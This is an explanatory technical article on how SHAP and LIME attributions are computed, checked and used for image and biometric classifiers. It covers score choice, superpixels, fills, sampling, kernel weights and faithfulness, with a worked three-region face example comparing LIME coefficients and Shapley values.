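# SHAP and LIME for image and biometric classifiers: how the explanations are made, checked and used

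## What is explained, and the choices an explanation requires

SHAP and LIME are two methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both follow the same basic procedure on images. The user hides parts of the picture, runs the model on each altered copy, and uses the changes in output to calculate a number for each part, called its attribution. A heatmap shows the attributions as colours over the picture. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it, so the same procedure works on photographs of dogs, tissue slides and faces.

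### From pixels to one number

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class it can choose from, say "wolf", "husky" and "fox". Engineers call the raw numbers logits, and a logit can be any real number. Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the probability of class $i$ is

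$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An explanation needs one number to explain, called the score. For a classifier, this is usually the probability or the logit of a single class. Ribeiro and colleagues explained probabilities, while *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) used the logit of the winning class. The choice matters because a probability depends on every logit. For example, hiding a patch of snow can raise the probability of "husky" just by lowering the logit for "wolf".

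Logits have a different weakness, which is that they can all shift by the same constant without changing any of the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a standard image network, with an alteration that changed the logits but not the probabilities. Heatmaps from the logits were strongly distorted, while heatmaps from the probabilities stayed the same. The demonstration used Grad-CAM, a method that works from a network's gradients, but the same arithmetic would affect LIME or SHAP on logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that some families of heatmap methods did better on probabilities and others on logits, so neither is always the better score. It also found that work in the field often doesn't make clear which of the two it explains.

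Once the score is fixed, the explanation applies to that score on that image. In one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and Ribeiro and colleagues produced a separate explanation for each class. The one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which partly explains why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Such explanations are local. A global explanation would describe how the model behaves across a whole dataset, which cannot be reliably inferred from a local one because a region that matters a great deal in one photograph may matter little in the next.

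Developers want explanations because accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, not how it reaches its answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier trained mostly on photographs with a highway in the background. The classifier can do very well on test photographs from the same collection by relying on the highway, then fail on a car in a field.

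### Hiding part of the image

One can test whether a classifier relies on the car or the highway in a photograph by covering the highway and running the classifier again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a grey square to test whether their network located the object in an image or relied on the surroundings. They covered different portions of the image in turn and recorded the probability of the correct class, which dropped sharply when the square covered the object. If the square moves across the whole image in fixed steps, the drops form a heatmap.

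However, a grey square may itself add a new feature to which the network responds. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead, to reduce this risk.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss regions that the classifier depends on, whatever colour is used to cover them. Suppose a face classifier needs only one visible eye, and either will do. Covering either eye alone hardly changes the score, so both look unimportant, although the classifier depends on having one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with text. A procedure that removed words one at a time did badly at recovering the words that a decision tree used, because changing a single word often had no effect on the output.

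LIME and SHAP get around this by hiding many different combinations of parts. LIME hides random combinations and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the resulting scores; this simple model is the surrogate. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z'_1 + \dots + \phi_M z'_M,$$

where $M$ is the number of parts, $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $\phi_0$ is a starting value, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of part $i$. That left open which numbers $\phi_i$ to use. For an answer they went to game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. They weren't the first to apply Shapley's rule to models: Lipovetsky and Conklin had done so for linear regression in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko later did so by sampling.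 What Lundberg and Lee added was a proof that, given three reasonable-sounding requirements, only the Shapley values will do for explanations of this form, together with a way of estimating them by a regression much like LIME's.

### Five choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input and found that three choices define each one: how the method removes a part, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements as an explanation. These choices are independent, and by combining them in new ways the researchers constructed more than 60 further methods, so LIME and SHAP are two of many possible combinations. For images, two more choices matter in practice: how to divide the picture and how many altered copies to run. Anyone who explains an image classifier this way therefore settles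 five things, deliberately or by accepting a program's defaults: the score to explain, the regions, the fill that replaces removed regions, the number of altered copies, and the way of sharing credit among regions.

A region is a group of pixels that the method hides or shows together. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that single pixels make poor units because one pixel means nothing to a person and pixel values vary in ways nobody can see. LIME normally uses superpixels, which are regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), in its formal account of LIME on images, states that each pixel must belong to exactly one region, whatever technique is used. The regions also limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".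 No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the sepia covers the whole image.

A typical network accepts only complete images, so hiding a region means replacing it with something, called the fill. Accounts of LIME's fill differ. The original paper greys out the superpixel, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing it with an average of neighbouring pixels. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people, uses the mean colour of the whole image. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the score over many possible values for the missing part, which come from a set called the background distribution. Some fills produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's response to these out-of-distribution images may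 be arbitrary.

An explanation also requires choosing how many altered copies of the image to run. With $M$ regions there are $2^M$ sets of regions that could be visible: 8 for three regions, and more than a thousand trillion for fifty. That is too many to run, so both methods normally use a random sample. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples on small images of handwritten digits. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both methods are approximate and random, and that any claim about their stability has to account for this.

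The last choice is how to turn the recorded scores into attributions. The grey-square method uses the drop in score from hiding one patch. LIME uses the coefficients of its surrogate model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which is a region's average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could reveal the regions.

"We used LIME" is an incomplete description of an explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) warns that poor settings lead to unfaithful or unstable results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) calls LIME highly sensitive to the segmentation, to the way it alters the image, and to the kernel width, which controls how much weight LIME gives to copies far from the original. It advises researchers to report the segmentation strategy, the kernel width and the sampling parameters. A reader probably needs at least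 these to repeat the explanation.

### Faithful, stable, plausible

People judge explanations by at least three standards, and it's easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the classifier actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It then labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". A heatmap faithful to this classifier would attribute that label to the snow rather than the husky's muzzle. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. It is more useful to know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular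 task or range of inputs.

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the random seed, the settings or the image change slightly. If changing only the seed moves LIME's attribution for the eyes from 0.4 to 0.1, the explanation is unstable. High stability proves little by itself. Xu-Darme and colleagues included a sham method that returns the same map for every image, and it scored perfectly on a common measure of stability. They also point out that when tiny changes to the image cause large changes in the classifier's output, a faithful explanation may have to change too, and the measure penalises it.

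Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A heatmap that highlights the eyes will look right to a border officer even if the classifier relied on the backdrop. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

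Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among the works that blur the two standards. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly by showing that its attributions agreed with how people divided credit in simple made-up cases. In one of these, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. The participants knew the whole rule, so their answers are some evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but no evidence about a network whose rule nobody knows.

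### The biometric tasks

Biometric systems work with features such as the face, fingerprint or iris. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, treats biometric identification as automated recognition that establishes who someone is by comparing their data with the data of many people in a database. Biometric verification is a one-to-one check of a person's data against the data on file for the identity they claim. Presentation attack detection decides whether someone is trying to defeat the system by presenting something to the sensor, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. Deepfake detection decides whether an image, video or recording that seems authentic was generated or manipulated by AI.

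The score to be explained depends on the task. For identification and verification, a network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the similarity of two embeddings, so there are two images to explain. A presentation attack detector works on a single image or video. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which each algorithm returned a number from −1 (certain that there was no attack) to +1 (certain that there was one). The tests covered physical objects shown to a camera but not injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital image or video, such as a deepfake, straight into the system.

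Researchers usually argue that these detectors should be explained so that people can trust them. Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, observe that most deep-learning detectors of presentation attacks give users a decision without a reason. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) notes that free online deepfake detectors are becoming popular with the public, and expects explanations to build confidence in their results. They may well do so, but a plausible heatmap can build confidence even when it does not faithfully show what the detector relied on.

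### A face in three regions

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem of sharing credit. A face classifier's score is the probability that a photograph shows a particular employee. The user divides the photograph into three regions, the eyes (E), the nose (N) and the backdrop (B), and picks a fill for hidden regions. Three regions give only eight sets of visible regions, so the user can run the classifier on all of them without sampling.

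| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| E | 0.20 |
| N | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 |
| E and N | 0.60 |
| E and B | 0.20 |
| N and B | 0.20 |
| E, N and B | 0.90 |

The user has now made four of the five choices. The last is how to divide credit among the regions for the 0.80 rise in the score, from 0.10 with everything hidden to 0.90 with everything visible. The backdrop adds nothing by itself, but it raises the score from 0.60 to 0.90 when the eyes and the nose are both visible.

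## Fitting a local surrogate with LIME

LIME divides the credit by regression, choosing the surrogate's starting value and coefficients so that the surrogate's predictions come as close as possible to the scores of the altered copies. With three regions there are only eight scores to fit, so the fit can be calculated by hand. For a real photograph, LIME has to use a random sample of copies, and the result depends on how the program draws the sample and weights each copy.

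### From the image to the coefficients

The open-source LIME package, which Ribeiro wrote to accompany the 2016 paper, first divides the image into superpixels. Its default algorithm, quickshift, links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser area, where density depends on both colour and position. It then cuts the long links and treats each remaining cluster as a superpixel. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per image on average in its experiments.

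The program then hides each region with probability 1/2 and records the result in a vector $z$, which has one entry per region, 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. By default it makes 1,000 such vectors and sets the first to all ones so that the copies always include the original image.

Next it turns each vector into a picture. If a pixel $u$ in region $j$ has the value $x_u$ in the original, its value in the altered copy is

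$$\tilde{x}_u = z_j x_u + (1 - z_j)\, r_u,$$

where $r_u$ is the fill. The default fill is the mean colour of the region itself. A comment in the code describes it as the mean colour of the image, but the code computes a separate mean for each region, which may explain some of the disagreement about what LIME's fill is.

The classifier runs on all 1,000 copies and returns a probability for every class each time. The same copies can therefore be used to explain several classes, and the package fits a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable classes.

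A typical copy has half its regions missing, so LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It measures closeness on the vectors, not on the pictures. For a copy with $k$ of $M$ regions visible, the default cosine distance to the all-ones vector is

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{k/M},$$

and the weight of the copy is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, or bandwidth, with a default of 0.25. Only the number of visible regions matters here. Hiding a sky that fills a third of the photograph lowers a copy's weight no more than hiding a shirt button.

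The last calculation is a weighted ridge regression. With $f_i$ for the score of copy $i$, the program chooses the starting value $\phi_0$ and the coefficients $\phi_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(f_i - \phi_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j^2 .$$

The first part sums the surrogate's squared errors, giving more weight to copies closer to the original image. The second part, the ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero, which makes them more stable when there are few copies relative to the number of regions. The default $\lambda$ is 1.

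Users usually see less than the full list of coefficients. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default picture marks the five regions with the largest positive coefficients. It leaves out any region that counts against the class, and it marks a region with a coefficient of 0.004 the same way as one with 0.4.

Several of these settings differ from those in the original paper, although both versions go by the name of LIME.

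| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME package |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | superpixels from any standard algorithm | superpixels from quickshift |
| Fill | grey | mean colour of each region |
| Which regions stay visible | a random number of random draws | a coin flip for each region |
| Distance | Euclidean, for images | cosine |
| Regression | Lasso picks a limited number of regions, then least squares sets their coefficients | ridge regression on all regions |
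| Regions shown | up to 10 in the guitar example | top 5 with positive coefficients |

The sampling row matters because the paper also draws the number of visible regions at random, so a fair share of its copies have nearly everything visible. Coin flips almost never produce such copies when there are many regions.

### The face, with and without closeness weights

Suppose first that all eight versions of the three-region face count equally and there is no ridge penalty. Each coefficient is then the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. For the eyes,

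$$\frac{0.20 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.90}{4} - \frac{0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20}{4} = 0.475 - 0.15 = 0.325.$$

The nose also gets 0.325, since its scores follow the same pattern, and the backdrop gets 0.35 − 0.275 = 0.075.

The coefficients add up to 0.725, which is 0.075 less than the 0.80 rise in the classifier's score. This is because they add up to the rise in the surrogate's output, which goes from −0.05 with everything hidden to 0.675 with everything visible, while the classifier's score goes from 0.10 to 0.90. The regression does not require the two to match at either end.

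The default closeness weights change the fitted values considerably. The intact photograph has a weight of 1, a copy with one region hidden about 0.76, a copy with two hidden about 0.24, and the copy with everything hidden about 0.0003. Refitting with these weights, again without the penalty, gives 0.49 for the eyes, 0.49 for the nose and 0.17 for the backdrop, with a starting value of −0.35.

| Visible regions | Classifier's score | Default weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
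|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.0003 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| E alone, or N alone | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.275 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.025 | −0.19 |
| E and N | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B with either E or N | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| E, N and B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.80 |

The backdrop's coefficient more than doubles because the backdrop only affects the score when the eyes and the nose are both visible. With equal weights, that is one of four situations that count equally, so the coefficient includes only a quarter of the 0.30 rise. The default weights favour copies close to the original, in which the eyes and the nose are usually visible. The same shift raises the other two coefficients, and the total is now 1.16, well above 0.80, so the 0.17 is not the backdrop's share of the rise in the score.

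As the kernel width approaches zero, only the original image and the copies with a single hidden region still affect the fit, and the coefficients approach 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30. These are the drops in score from hiding each region alone, which the grey-square method also measures. The kernel width therefore partly determines what the explanation measures, which ranges from the effect of hiding one region in an otherwise complete image, with a narrow kernel, to the average effect of hiding it over all combinations, with a wide one.

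The ridge penalty hardly matters here if the package generates its usual 1,000 copies. Each of the eight combinations would appear about 125 times, and the penalty would lower the coefficients by less than 0.01. If the user ran each combination only once, the same penalty would cut the coefficients to about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.03.

### How local is the neighbourhood?

An image with only three regions is unusual because three in eight of its coin-flip copies have exactly one region hidden, and the closeness weights can emphasise these. With 60 regions, about three quarters of the copies have between 26 and 34 regions visible, and their default weights all lie between 0.39 and 0.61, so they count about equally. Fewer than one copy in 10,000 has 45 or more regions visible. The sample therefore has few or no close copies for the weights to emphasise, and the "local" surrogate mostly describes how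 the classifier behaves on images with about half their regions hidden.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make the same complaint about LIME's sample in *GLIME*. They treated each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a vector of pixel values, and found that the distance from the altered copies to the original was about 0.7 times the original's length. Blacking out half of an evenly lit image would give about the same figure.

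They also argue that LIME's weights are so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This part of their analysis uses squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. With 20 regions, half of them hidden, and a width of 0.25, their formula gives a copy a weight of about $10^{-70}$, while the package's default formula gives the same copy a weight of 0.50. The argument is sound for the kernel they analysed but doesn't carry over directly to the package's defaults, and a kernel width means little unless the distance measure is also given.

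### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values, the limit explanation, depend on the classifier, the image and the settings but no longer on the luck of the draw. The general formula is complicated. When the kernel is very wide, so that all copies count equally, it reduces to

$$\phi_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big),$$

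where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average score over all combinations of regions and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1]$ is the average over those in which region $j$ is visible. For the eyes in the example, this is 2 × (0.475 − 0.3125) = 0.325, as before. Given how evenly the default weights treat most copies when there are 60 regions, this simple version should be a fair guide to ordinary photographs too.

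One consequence is that adding models' outputs adds their explanations. If a system averages the probabilities from two classifiers, its limit explanation is the average of theirs, provided that the regions, fill and kernel are the same. Likewise, the explanation for the difference between the "husky" and "wolf" logits is the difference between their explanations. Explanations for logits can't be added in this way to explain a softmax probability, because the probability is not a sum of logits.

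To see whether LIME gives sensible answers on a classifier whose workings are known, Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in some fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, which is exactly right. If the shape spreads over $p$ regions and the fill is black, each of them gets about

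$$\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

when the kernel is wide. The reason is that the detector fires only when all $p$ regions are visible, which happens in a fraction $1/2^p$ of all copies and in $1/2^{p-1}$ of those where a given one of the regions is visible. Twice the difference is $1/2^{p-1}$. Five runs on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies each, matched the theory closely.

Garreau and Mardaoui find this result reassuring because the relevant regions share the credit equally and the others get none. But the coefficients shrink quickly as the shape covers more regions. When it covers five, each gets a coefficient of about 0.06, for a total of 0.31, even though hiding any one of them takes the score from 1 to 0. The coefficients don't depend on how much of the shape each region contains, so a segmentation that puts one corner of an eye in a separate region roughly halves the eye's coefficient.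 A low coefficient may therefore mean that a region doesn't affect the score, or that the score depends on that region together with several others.

### When the fill looks like the region

For a classifier that is itself linear, and so gives each pixel a fixed coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the limit is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in \text{region } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u).$$

For a linear classifier, the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficients, because a linear surrogate can reproduce the classifier exactly whatever the weights. The coefficient for an area still depends on the difference between its original pixels and the fill. If they are nearly the same, the coefficient is close to zero however strongly the classifier relies on that area. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, the classifier's largest pixel coefficients were in a corner that was already black,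 and LIME with a black fill gave that corner a coefficient of zero.

The default fill can also hide the influence of a region. Suppose a classifier uses only the total brightness of the backdrop. Replacing the backdrop with its mean colour leaves that total unchanged, so LIME gives the backdrop a coefficient of exactly zero.

Real classifiers are not linear, but *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a similar problem with a photograph of a husky in snow. Replacing patches of snow with their mean colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. If a classifier relied on the snow, hiding it this way might barely change the score. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a grey fill in their own husky experiment, so the objection applies more to people who repeat the experiment with the package's defaults. Sokol and Flach also note that when regions follow the outlines of objects,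 the outlines remain visible as boundaries between patches of colour.

The choice of fill colour can change the scores substantially. The Inception v3 network gave the intact photograph an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". With ten of the eleven regions replaced by their mean colours, it still gave 77%. When Sokol and Flach used black instead, the probability fell to 9% and "Siberian husky" became the top class at 59%. They then ran LIME twice on the same set of on/off vectors, once with each fill. The top two regions had coefficients of 0.409 and 0.326 with the mean colours, and 0.299 and 0.332 with black, which reversed their order.

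### The link to integrated gradients

The linear formula also connects LIME to integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network's internals. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the fill to the original image, averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. If the classifier is smooth enough for a linear approximation along this path, LIME's coefficient for a region should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

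Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per collection by comparing the top five regions from each method. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On 32-by-32 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On full-size photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for random choices. An index of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five regions.

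Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient calculations per image, compared with LIME's 1,000 runs of the classifier, so it may be a rough substitute that takes less computation when gradients are available. The overlap between the two methods' lists isn't evidence that either list is faithful, since both methods depend on the same fill. The link between the methods also fails completely for a model such as a random forest, whose output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

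### How many copies are enough?

The convergence theorem comes with a number of copies that is sure to be sufficient. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving aside a slowly growing logarithm, it increases in proportion to

$$M^7 e^{4/\nu^2}.$$

With the default width of 0.25, $4/\nu^2$ is 64, and $e^{64}$ is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Suppose the score is a probability, the image has 60 regions, and the user wants a 95% chance that the whole list of coefficients is within 0.1 of the limit. With the constants from the full theorem, the guarantee requires about $3 \times 10^{49}$ copies. The three-region face would require about $2 \times 10^{40}$, although only eight different copies of it exist.

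The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at 1,000 copies, or at any number a computer could run. LIME may need far fewer copies than the theorem requires, because the bound has to cover every possible classifier, and the digit experiment came close to the limit with the default 1,000. Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee "quite poor" when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. The theorem is a good reason to study the limit explanation, but we need experiments to tell whether a particular run has come close to it. Tan and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph for which two random seeds gave clearly different explanations even with 16,384 copies.

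### How well the surrogate fits

More copies bring the coefficients closer to those of the best linear surrogate, but the best one may still be a poor description of the classifier. The usual measure of fit is R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for copy $i$ and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average score. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average each time. The face example has an R-squared of 0.76 with equal weights and 0.87 with the default ones.

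When R-squared is low, the coefficients can be badly misleading. Suppose a forgery detector checks for a mismatch between the left and right halves of a face, and returns 0.9 if exactly one half is hidden and 0.1 if both or neither are. Showing the left half raises the score by 0.8 when the right half is hidden and lowers it by 0.8 when the right half is visible. If all four combinations are weighted equally, both coefficients and R-squared are zero. Someone looking only at the coefficients would conclude that the detector ignores the face, when it depends entirely on how the two halves compare.

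Milder failures of the same kind occur in real networks. In the husky photograph, the region with the largest coefficient by itself gave a 77% probability of "Eskimo dog". Adding the second region, whose coefficient was 0.326, raised that to only 81%. Sokol and Flach point out that neighbouring regions often carry overlapping information, and a linear surrogate cannot represent that one makes the other nearly redundant.

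The package calculates R-squared for every explanation using the same copies it used to fit the surrogate, which makes the fit look better than it is. Ordinary least squares with 60 regions and 100 copies would give an average R-squared of about 0.6 even if the scores were pure noise. With 1,000 copies, the average would be only about 0.06. A fairer test would measure the surrogate's errors on new copies.

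The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original image, which is worth comparing with the classifier's score. With equal weights, the surrogate for the face predicts 0.675 for the intact photograph, while the classifier gives 0.90. The surrogate's R-squared of 0.76 does not show this large error on the image being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that a classifier may be too non-linear, even close to the image, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fit on the sampled copies, showing that estimate to the user, and perhaps using it to choose a different kind of surrogate. The default picture of five highlighted regions does not show how well the surrogate fits. This omission could matter a great deal, because Tan and colleagues report an R-squared close to zero for LIME on their sample photograph, though the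 kernel in their analysis may partly explain the low value.

Sokol and Flach replaced the linear formula with a decision tree, which splits the copies according to which regions are visible. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the tree showed that either of two pairs of regions was enough for the label "tennis ball". Both pairs included the region showing most of the ball, each with a different neighbouring region. A list of coefficients cannot express "this region and either of those two". A tree with a separate leaf for every combination of regions fits the classifier perfectly, but it needs $2^M$ leaves. For the three-region face, the eight leaves would only repeat the table of scores.

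## Computing Shapley values for an image

SHAP starts from the same table of scores but reduces it to one number per region. Suppose someone uncovers the face one region at a time and credits each region with the change in score when it appears. The credit depends on the order. Uncovering the eyes first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a credit of 0.10, while uncovering them last raises it from 0.20 to 0.90, a credit of 0.70. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

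### The face, worked out in full

Three regions have six possible orders.

| Order | Eyes | Nose | Backdrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, N, B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| E, B, N | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| N, E, B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| N, B, E | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, E, N | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B, N, E | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Each row adds up to 0.80, the whole rise in the score, so the averages do too.

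Many orders repeat the same comparison, and the usual formula groups them. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the regions in $S$ visible, and $N$ is the set of all $M$ regions, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the regions in $S$, and no others, come before region $i$. For the eyes, this gives

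$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70) = 0.35.$$

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden.
- Symmetry: two regions that have the same effect in every situation get the same attribution, as the eyes and the nose do here.
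- Dummy: a region that never changes the score gets zero. The backdrop is not a dummy, because it adds 0.30 once the eyes and the nose are visible.
- Linearity: if a system adds the scores of two classifiers, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different list of axioms. They renamed efficiency "local accuracy" and added consistency, which requires that a region's attribution not fall if the classifier changes so that the region adds at least as much as before in every situation. They concluded that any other attributions of the additive form, including LIME's, must break one of these two rules. The axioms only govern how to divide the scores in the table. Filling the hidden regions differently would produce a different table and different Shapley values, which would satisfy the axioms just as well.

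### Why LIME gives a different answer

With equal weights, LIME gave the eyes and the nose 0.325 each and the backdrop 0.075. These add up to 0.725, which is 0.075 short of the full 0.80. An equivalent description of the Shapley value helps explain the shortfall. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) trace this description to John Harsanyi in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*. The surplus of a set of regions is the amount its members add together, minus the surpluses of the smaller sets inside it. The eyes alone have a surplus of 0.10, as does the nose. The eyes and nose together have a surplus of 0.30, and so do all three regions together. Every other surplus is zero.

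The Shapley value divides each surplus equally among the regions in the set. The eyes get their own 0.10, half of the pair's 0.30 and a third of the three-way 0.30, for a total of 0.35. Equal-weight LIME also gives the eyes half of the pair's surplus, but it gives each region only a quarter of the three-way surplus, leaving the last quarter, 0.075, unassigned.

The gap between LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values widens as the output depends jointly on more regions. For the shape detector that needs all five of its regions, LIME's coefficients were about 0.06 each and added up to 0.31, while the Shapley values are 0.20 each and add up to 1.

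LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if its weights change. In KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee drop the ridge penalty and give a copy with $k$ of $M$ regions visible the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $M$, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden image and on the intact one. With three regions, the other six copies each have a weight of 1/3. KernelSHAP on the face is therefore the equal-weight LIME regression with the added condition that the surrogate output exactly 0.10 for the fully hidden image and exactly 0.90 for the intact one. This condition changes the three attributions to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10.

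With more regions, the weights also matter. They are largest for copies with nearly all regions visible or nearly all hidden, where the effect of a single region is easiest to see. If the program draws copies of a 60-region image in proportion to these weights, about 39% have 45 or more regions visible and another 39% have 15 or fewer. LIME's coin flips hardly ever produce copies of either kind.

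### Two ways of sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's score for every possible set of visible regions. With 50 regions, that is about $10^{15}$ runs, which would take about 36,000 years at 1,000 runs a second.

Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. For each order, the program uncovers the regions one by one and records each change in the score, so about $M$ runs of the classifier give one measurement for each region. The method assumes nothing about the classifier, and its attributions add up correctly however few orders the user draws, but each one carries sampling error. For the face, the single order E, N, B gives attributions of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. Averaging these with the results from the reverse order, B, N, E, gives 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, which is much closer to the exact answer. Adding the reverse of each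 order is called antithetical sampling.

KernelSHAP samples sets of regions instead of orders and fits all the attributions at once by regression. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the result is exact for a purely additive score once the sampled sets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. When regions interact, as in the face, sampling error remains.

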